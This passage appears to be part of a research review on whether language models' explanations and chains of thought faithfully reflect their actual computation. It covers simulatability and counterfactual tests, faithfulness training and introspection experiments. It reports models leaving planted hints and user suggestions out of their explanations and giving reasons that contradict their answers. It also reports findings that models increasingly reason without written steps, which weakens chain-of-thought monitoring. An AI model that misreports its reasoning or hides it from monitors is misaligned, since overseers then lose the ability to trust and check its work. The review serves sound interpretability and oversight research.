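Barez and colleagues examined how often researchers overlook these problems. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They then had GPT-4o sort excerpts from each paper into five levels, based on which of the paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation. By this test, 21.7 percent of the papers had a central claim that would be false. Most of these used the chain of thought within their method, for instance to diagnose a model's errors, and 3.1 percent of all the papers relied on it for safety or deployment.

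The true share may be much lower. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers themselves, their label was within one level of GPT-4o's for 80 of them. GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the researchers had placed lower. It should put about 22 papers from a random sample of 100 in those levels, so nearly half of those 22 may have been misclassified. Most of the ten used chains of thought as a training signal, or in a similar role, without claiming that the chains explained anything.

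The researchers added automated and manual checks for papers in high-stakes fields. They found that 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots relied on chains of thought in this way. Interpretability specialists seem more cautious. Of 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal, 20 used chain of thought as the means of interpretation, and 165 didn't use it at all.

### When a model needs to write its steps down

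Some papers may be justified in relying on chains of thought, because a model can't solve certain problems without writing out the steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces a token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that a model of fixed depth can't solve some problems in which each step depends on the last and longer inputs need more steps. One example is deciding whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. If the model writes a running tally, it can read the tally back and continue from there. Researchers have found parts of models that use earlier steps in this way, such as attention heads that read "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

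Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Written reasoning changed the answer more often when the sum was harder and when the model was smaller. On seven of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, it also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might sometimes do better with a less capable model.

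Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, call the two possibilities computation and rationalisation. They looked for the difference in the activations of Qwen 3-4B, a small open model, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated safe requests from unsafe ones, then inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning. In easy cases, the activations moved a little along this direction and soon returned, while in hard cases the shift lasted several more steps. Some difference was to be expected, since the researchers had defined hard cases as those in which errors in the reasoning badly affected the model's performance. But the activations show that the flawed step kept influencing the model after it appeared.

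A model may also be more likely to reveal a hint when it needs to write down its steps. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned hints far more often when the hints were equations they had to work out than when the hints simply gave the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so harder tasks might have led the models to mention more of the hints. Even then, a model that needs to write out a long calculation may leave out that it chose that calculation because of something the user said.

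How hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its steps also varies from one model to the next. Without writing out its steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that the features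 of AI systems that let overseers catch bad behaviour are getting weaker. So even if a test shows that one model depends on its written steps, its successor may be able to do the same work without them.

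## Testing an explanation by predicting what the model will do

An explanation of one answer usually implies something about other answers. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, it should be less likely to make the same diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model, whether it wrote its reasons before or after answering.

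### Guessing the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a second model, the predictor, to measure simulatability in the sense of how far an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset. In most of the datasets it differs from the first in one or two features, such as age or blood pressure.
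3. The predictor reads both cases and the model's first answer, then guesses the model's answer to the second case.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the second case, and the researchers score both guesses.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. A predictor that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain no more than 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

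normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. It now makes 20 mistakes in a hundred guesses instead of 30, so the explanations have removed a third of its mistakes. The normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent. A negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

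The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Newer models have since overtaken the best of these. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered incomes, employees leaving their jobs, a bank's marketing, and driving dilemmas in which every option kills someone. Every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour, averaged over five predictors. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, came last on both measures, but Gemma 3 4B, also small, came first. Above a modest size, larger models' explanations weren't reliably more helpful.

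One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help predict a model's answer. In the first, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time with the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had stayed longer, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors predicted this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did after reading Claude's.

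The normalised gain varied widely. It was 42.8 percent on the diabetes cases but only 6.0 percent on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors much worse (−30.4 percent). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue again.

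Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The label may exaggerate the harm, because an explanation can count as highly misleading even if the predictors guessed just as badly without it.

### What the predictor learns

Explanations might improve predictions without giving any information about the particular model being predicted. Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. They wrongly predicted a switch in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the model kept its answer, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 percent. Any text that argued firmly for the model's first answer might have had a similar effect, though Mayne and colleagues treat the reduction as a benefit of explanations.

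They therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the top three models in each family, the normalised gain was between 30.2 and 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and between 28.0 and 33.2 percent with borrowed ones. A model's own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so borrowed explanations gave about nine-tenths of the gain. The borrowed explanations may often have been true, since two models can give the same answer for the same reason. But the predictors mostly learned how a capable model would approach such a case, and learned much less that was specific to the model they were predicting.

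The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. This is partly because the stronger predictors had less room to improve, but their normalised gains were also lower, at about 23 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent. An even stronger predictor might gain less still from the explanations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar test on reading comprehension. They asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points, and chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. In one case, without the model's reasoning, GPT-5 mini predicted that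 the model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini used it to predict correctly that the model would decline to answer.

That remark is about the passage, so it would help predict any careful reader's answers. Llama 3 8B's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama itself and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other models. Hong and Roth also tried a fixed sentence stating which part of the passage the model had mainly relied on, according to a separate method that alters the input and measures the effect. The sentence added 10 to 17 points, far more than the explanations the models wrote after answering.

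These studies used models as predictors, but explanations are meant for people. Hong and Roth's earlier *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Explanations have done less well on odd behaviour from ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected responses and then edits the prompt to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B was given a programming function, randomNum(max, min), and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, because the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 when the system renamed them a and b.

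Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on explanations of such findings. The trained models' explanations of new cases helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they included specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. The task is harder than judging a patient from a short list of features, where an explanation only has to indicate which features matter. Nothing in a question about code indicates that the parameter names are a likely source of error.

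### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In a counterfactual test, researchers add a single factor to the input and examine its effect. The test resembles the planted-hint experiments, except that researchers can also count the cases in which the addition made no difference.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, gave Llama 2 70B the sentence "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model answered that they might or might not be. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model answered that the statements conflicted: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is bad, because a joyous horse can be thin, but the explanation names the word that changed the answer.

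For each insertion, let I be 1 if the inserted text changed the model's decision and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions that text and 0 if it doesn't. The original counterfactual test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, used only cases where I = 1 and counted an explanation as unfaithful if M = 0. Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would then always mention the inserted text.

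Something close to this happened in their experiments. On commonsense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out an influential word 24.1 percent of the time, which looked better than the 29.3 percent on pairs of sentences like the one about the horses. But its explanations of the commonsense answers were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words almost as often when the words had made no difference as when they had.

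A better score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation across many insertions between whether an insertion changes the decision (I) and whether the explanation mentions it (M). Suppose researchers make 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the decision. The explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80.

| | Mentioned (M = 1) | Not mentioned (M = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed (I = 1) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
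| Decision unchanged (I = 0) | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The correlation multiplies the two cells where I and M agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 / 1,732 ≈ 0.58

Now suppose the model writes longer explanations, which mention 15 of the 20 influential insertions but also 60 of the 80 others. The original test gives the same result as before, with 5 of 20 explanations unfaithful. But Phi-CCT falls to zero, because 15 × 20 − 60 × 5 = 0, and a reader who sees the inserted word in an explanation learns nothing about whether it mattered. If a model mentions every insertion, M never varies and so can't correlate with I, and researchers score this as zero too.

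Siegel and colleagues used a finer measure than a simple yes or no for I. They added up how far the insertion moved the model's probabilities for all the possible answers and halved the total:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The measure counts a shift from 1 to 49 percent as large, even though the answer stays the same, but a shift from 49 to 51 percent as tiny, even though the answer may flip. On this measure, the correlation for Llama 2 70B was 0.411 on the sentence pairs and 0.083 on the commonsense questions, which reverses the ranking from the original test. Phi-CCT is easier to calculate but doesn't distinguish large shifts in probability from small ones.

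### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

A score that a program can calculate can also be used to train a model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B this way. They inserted into each prompt either a random adjective or adverb, or an opinion that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They compared the model's answers with and without the insertion, then had it explain the answer it gave with the insertion. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if M equalled I, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compared 16 explanations for each prompt and made those with higher rewards more likely.

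In the table above, 85 of the 100 explanations would earn the reward. But a model could earn it 80 times by never mentioning the insertion, regardless of what had influenced its decisions. The researchers removed this shortcut by choosing examples so that half of the insertions changed the decision. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would then be right only half the time.

The table below gives Phi-CCT before and after training. Each model was trained on one kind of insertion, using two sets of questions, then tested on new questions from those sets and on two other tasks.

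| Insertion | Model | New questions from the training tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar tasks are large. Cheah and colleagues describe transfer to new tasks as consistent, but their figures show it clearly only for opinions. This may be because the model can see both the teacher's suggestion and its own answer when it writes its explanation. If the two match, the suggestion probably had an effect, so a model could learn to mention the suggestion whenever they match. With a random adverb, there is no such match to notice. These explanations would still be useful to the doctor whose medical model follows suggestions, but the doctor could make the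 same comparison without them.

Evidence that training transfers from one kind of insertion to the other is weaker, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives a Phi-CCT of 0.178 for a Llama model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the table lists that figure for a Llama model trained on opinions and tested on random words. Qwen showed no comparable effect.

The reward also depends on matching words, so reasonable explanations sometimes earn nothing. In one example, Qwen judged that a sentence about a woman posing as a soccer player implied that "a model is doing a shoot", but became unsure when the researchers inserted "smilingly". Before training, it explained that the second sentence introduced "the idea of smiling", which the first didn't mention. This earned no reward because it didn't contain "smilingly". After training on opinions, the model wrote a very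 similar explanation that included the exact word and earned the reward.

The opposite error occurred in a question about someone giving directions. With the word "tutorially" inserted, a trained model answered that the person would want to make sure the directions were accurate, but explained that the person would not worry about whether they were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". The explanation contradicts the answer, but it received full marks because it contains the inserted word.

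Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that training may have changed the model's decisions as well as its explanations, and they didn't measure by how much. They labeled which insertions changed the decision only once, using the model before training, so some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions moving closer to those labels.

They also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to detect influences but didn't mention them when explaining an answer, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues used similar yes-or-no questions about the behaviour their system had found, such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed the description of the function. Their models improved on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, neither of which had been part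 of the training. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well after reading the same conversation. Li's proposal to train models to report their influences therefore has some support, but so far mostly for short answers and narrow kinds of influence. (Other researchers train models on measurements of their activations instead of on changes in their answers.)

### Consistency and its critics

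Some explanations are easy to check because they amount to a prediction, like the rewritten texts in the study by Randl and colleagues. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give the example of Llama 2 70B rejecting a candidate for a senior software job. They asked the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. When they submitted the new résumé in a separate conversation, the model accepted the candidate. The separate conversation is essential, since in the original one the model might have said yes only because the researchers had just asked for a résumé that would get that answer.

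They call this a self-consistency check. In another version, the model lists the words it needs to classify a text, the researchers black them out, and the model should then be unable to classify the text. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, edited texts worked best for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B, and texts the model had blacked out itself for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. But a model that does its own blacking out could pass by blacking out the entire text, and a failed check might only mean that a different prompt was needed. The checks also don't work on an ordinary paragraph of reasons.

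Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that these tests all measure only consistency. A model might use some parameters to answer and entirely different ones to explain, and the two outputs could still agree. Consistency would then be necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Researchers ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and found that the results rarely agreed. On sentence pairs, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent. The range was still 1 to 58 percent among the tests that examine chains of thought, so the spread isn't only due to other tests examining explanations written after the answer. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored either 0 or 100 percent on each chain-of-thought test because its answers didn't change when the researchers made their edits.

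Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They regard a close match as necessary for faithfulness, though they accept that CC-SHAP also falls short of testing faithfulness. But a faithful explanation might not produce a close match. Suppose the medical model truthfully wrote, "I ignored the burning pain and followed the user's suggestion." The input's words about pain would contribute to the explanation but not to the diagnosis, so CC-SHAP would give this truthful explanation a lower score.

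Their objection is right about mechanisms, but an insertion test can establish more than "consistency". If adding a teacher's opinion changes the answer, the opinion was a cause of the change, whichever parameters were involved. An explanation that cites the opinion is therefore correct about a cause of the change, not just about the model's other statements.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that tests based on altering inputs are unsuitable for self-explanations. They take up three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests:

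- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Their argument against the first, which the addition example already contradicts, is that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. This is a practical difficulty that repeated sampling can reduce, and Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt for this reason. The variation also explains only part of the errors that predictors make. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 percent, whereas the model's explanations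 achieved 35.6 percent.

The objection to the second assumption is more damaging. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an inserted word might change it just by disturbing the prompt, regardless of what the word means. An explanation that left out "joyous" would then be leaving out an accidental effect, which is hardly what people want a reason to describe. Karvonen and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from their evaluation, such as when a small edit changed a fictional character's name from Sarah to Anna.

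The third assumption matters most when researchers delete words. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still classify a review correctly after every emotional word is deleted, because it relies on other knowledge. They acknowledge that this result counts against an explanation that named those words as the basis for the answer. The simulatability test depends less on independence, since Mayne and colleagues deliberately allowed two features to change together. They also used real cases to avoid unnatural text.

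### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

When features change together, a wrong explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Suppose a model's diagnosis depends on blood pressure, but its explanation cites the patient's age. In real records, older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so many pairs of cases will differ in both. A predictor who believes the explanation will therefore often guess correctly. Changing one feature at a time would expose the error, but it could miss effects that depend on a combination of features.

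Even an explanation that names the right feature may misdescribe how the model used it. Suppose a model says, "I diagnosed heart disease because the patient is 70, and arteries stiffen with age." Researchers can test whether age affected the diagnosis by changing the age. But the explanation also suggests that the model reasoned about arteries, when it may only have learned that old age and heart disease often appear together in medical text. The predictor would do equally well in either case. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and define an explanation as a testable claim about the model's behaviour, leaving aside its internal computation.

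Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it carried the 1 is harder to test. On sums that the model gets right, the statement would have a simulatability gain of zero, because a predictor who can add doesn't need it to predict the answer. The test would then give no evidence for or against the statement. The model's mistakes might not show whether it is true either, because a forgotten carry and a poor estimate could both make the answer wrong by ten.

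## Whether a model has special access to its own workings

Tests of behaviour can't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku carried a 1, but the model that did the sum might have information about it that outside observers lack. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that language models have no such information. A true account of how a model reached an answer would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind it, and an explanation can't reflect these if the model has no access to them while writing it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

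Sarkar's argument starts from the claim that a model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. This is true, but a model also predicts tokens when it summarises a document, and the summary can be accurate because the model has the document to draw on. Sarkar also assumes that an explanation can't reflect a process without information about it. This is true almost by definition if "reflect" means more than "happen to match". For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it learned to in training, as Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

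The remaining premise is that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer. This is an empirical claim, and Sarkar states it only as a condition. Attention to earlier tokens may supply such information. Sarkar cites studies in which models misdescribed themselves, but models might also do so if they had the information and had never been trained to use it.

Sarkar's own standard also allows explanations that don't draw on activations. Sarkar counts LIME as a genuine explanation of a mechanism, although LIME only compares a model's outputs on slightly different inputs. A model that could correctly report how its answer would change if a sentence were removed from its input would give similar information.

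### Why the test needs a second model

Philosophers use "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can report without observing their own behaviour. Li makes a version of this one of three conditions for calling a model introspective:

- Self-consistency: the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internal mechanisms.
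- Causality: a change in the model's behaviour changes its description, and a change in the description changes the behaviour.
- Privileged access: the model describes itself better than a second model can, given equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

If further training made the medical model less likely to follow users' suggestions, causality would require its explanations to change too. Li would also like the reverse, so that a model trained to say it ignores suggestions would start to ignore them. Li concedes this may be impossible to enforce for every kind of change.

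The second model is a control. If it can infer equally well from the conversation that a user's suggestion affected a diagnosis, the first model's accuracy is not evidence that it drew on its own internals. The first model's explanations may still be true and useful, but they are likely to be wrong when the clues in the conversation are misleading.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare such reports to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter has just used on them, and concludes that they have a fever. They were replying to Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who proposed a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). On that definition, an accurate report counts as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause it. One of their examples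 was a model that wrote a sentence and then judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. (A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens.)

Song and colleagues asked four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures), and then to judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than other models did. But temperature only takes effect after the last layer, when software picks a token from the model's scores. It affects the activations only through the tokens already picked, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can report facts that their activations do contain.

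Even a very simple second model can be a useful control. To test whether a model knows its own activations, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to those activations, showed the model examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model succeeded, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they changed the task so that the groups were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common group.

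### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second model to test whether models could predict their own answers. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to continue "Early in 1931, the". In a separate conversation, the model continued with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the right answer was "i". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

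In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match, even though that training included no new examples of self-prediction. But the method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

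Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, silently working out its answer and then reading off the second character. That would give Llama an advantage over GPT-4o, which doesn't have Llama's parameters. But the advantage would disappear if GPT-4o could ask Llama the question, as Li's definition seems to allow. Song and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, yet their definition requires a model to beat any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Asking Llama the question takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its answer.

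Self-simulation could still be useful to the doctor, since a model might be able to report what it would have diagnosed without the suggestion.

### Training models to describe their internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could learn to describe both their activations and their answers. They used existing interpretability methods to obtain the correct descriptions, then trained models to write them.

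One task was to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, and took a description of each from Neuronpedia, a public database. The explainer model received a feature's list of numbers in place of a word and had to write that description. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description might be "city names".

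They tested the explainers on 1,550 new features, using a judge model to compare each description with the one in the database. They also gave the explainers whole activations, which had no reference descriptions, so they measured how well another model could use a description to predict which words would produce similar activations. Both scores in the table are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole activations |
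|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (better of two versions) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama 70B could explain it, especially on whole activations. It also learned from less data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, it reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent.

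But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well. Having similar activations seems to be what matters, and the two models' activations are nearly the same. Llama 70B's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activations into the 70B model's format. A version of Gemma 2 9B further trained to follow instructions explained Gemma 2 9B better than Gemma 2 9B explained itself, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture, since a model processes its own activations in their original format and any other model needs them translated. This makes a model or its close relative a good choice of explainer, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge in any richer sense.

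In another task, Qwen3-8B had to predict the effects of changing its activations. The researchers ran it on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. After training, Qwen predicted the exact result 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 percent for Qwen before training. But Qwen scored 59.9 percent when trained without seeing the replacement activation. It could predict most of the results from the sentence and the location of the change, so little of its success came from reading the activation.

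The last task was closest to the doctor's problem. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen was right about itself 83.4 percent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1 percent of the time. When Llama was the model being explained, Llama was right 63.8 percent of the time and Qwen 56.7 percent. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer to about two-thirds of the test questions.

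These are large improvements on the kind of influence that models tend to leave out of their explanations. Self-simulation might account for them, since the explainer only needs to predict how Qwen would answer the question without the suggestion. The researchers also tell the explainer which line to consider, but a doctor who didn't suspect that the suggestion had affected the answer wouldn't know to ask about it.

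### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested models' reports by changing their activations directly. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

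Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions where the answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes. False alarms were common in models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and in some versions trained differently to minimise refusals.

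Someone who read only the prompt could not have named the concept, so the model's report must have depended on its activations. Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on Sarkar's argument, because it tested how the model explained a word it appeared to have written earlier. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended on earlier activations, which contradicts the premise that such information is never available. The model was still wrong to say it had intended the word, because it hadn't chosen it. Like the people who defended a face they had rejected, it gave an explanation that fitted misleading evidence.

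Much of what the models wrote about injections may have been invented. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked, which excludes details such as Opus 4.1's description of one injection as "overly intense". After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" right after denying that it had detected anything.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong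 names, 74.8 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess the concept.

Some of the detections are doubtful as well. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also claimed 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 percent of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate, so they don't explain the whole effect.

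Singh and colleagues also wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, without editing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injection. Even when "manipulation of the text" was offered as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell prompt text from an injection. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model represents its own state as a state, rather than merely reacting to it. Li considers this less important for interpretability. A doctor would hardly need it either, but would need the model to distinguish between sources of influence, which these models couldn't do reliably.

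Research on the mechanism suggests that a real signal underlies the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress other features that promote the answer "No". Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. Olmo 3.1 32B first became able to tell the difference after training on preferences. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance and where in the text the model locates it.

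A model's denial may be no more reliable than its explanations. Suppressing the mechanism behind Gemma's refusals raised its rate of detecting injections from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of detection in the probabilities that Qwen-32B gave to possible replies, even though the injection occurred only during an earlier turn of the conversation. Sarkar recommends that chatbots answer requests for explanations with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour. Training models to give this disclaimer could also suppress accurate reports.

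### From one fact to the causes of a decision

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions. Those tasks mostly concern single facts, such as whether a concept is present in the activations. If the medical model correctly reported that the concept of reflux was active, the doctor would learn little, because that concept would be active in any model writing about reflux. The doctor needs to know whether the user's suggestion led to the diagnosis.

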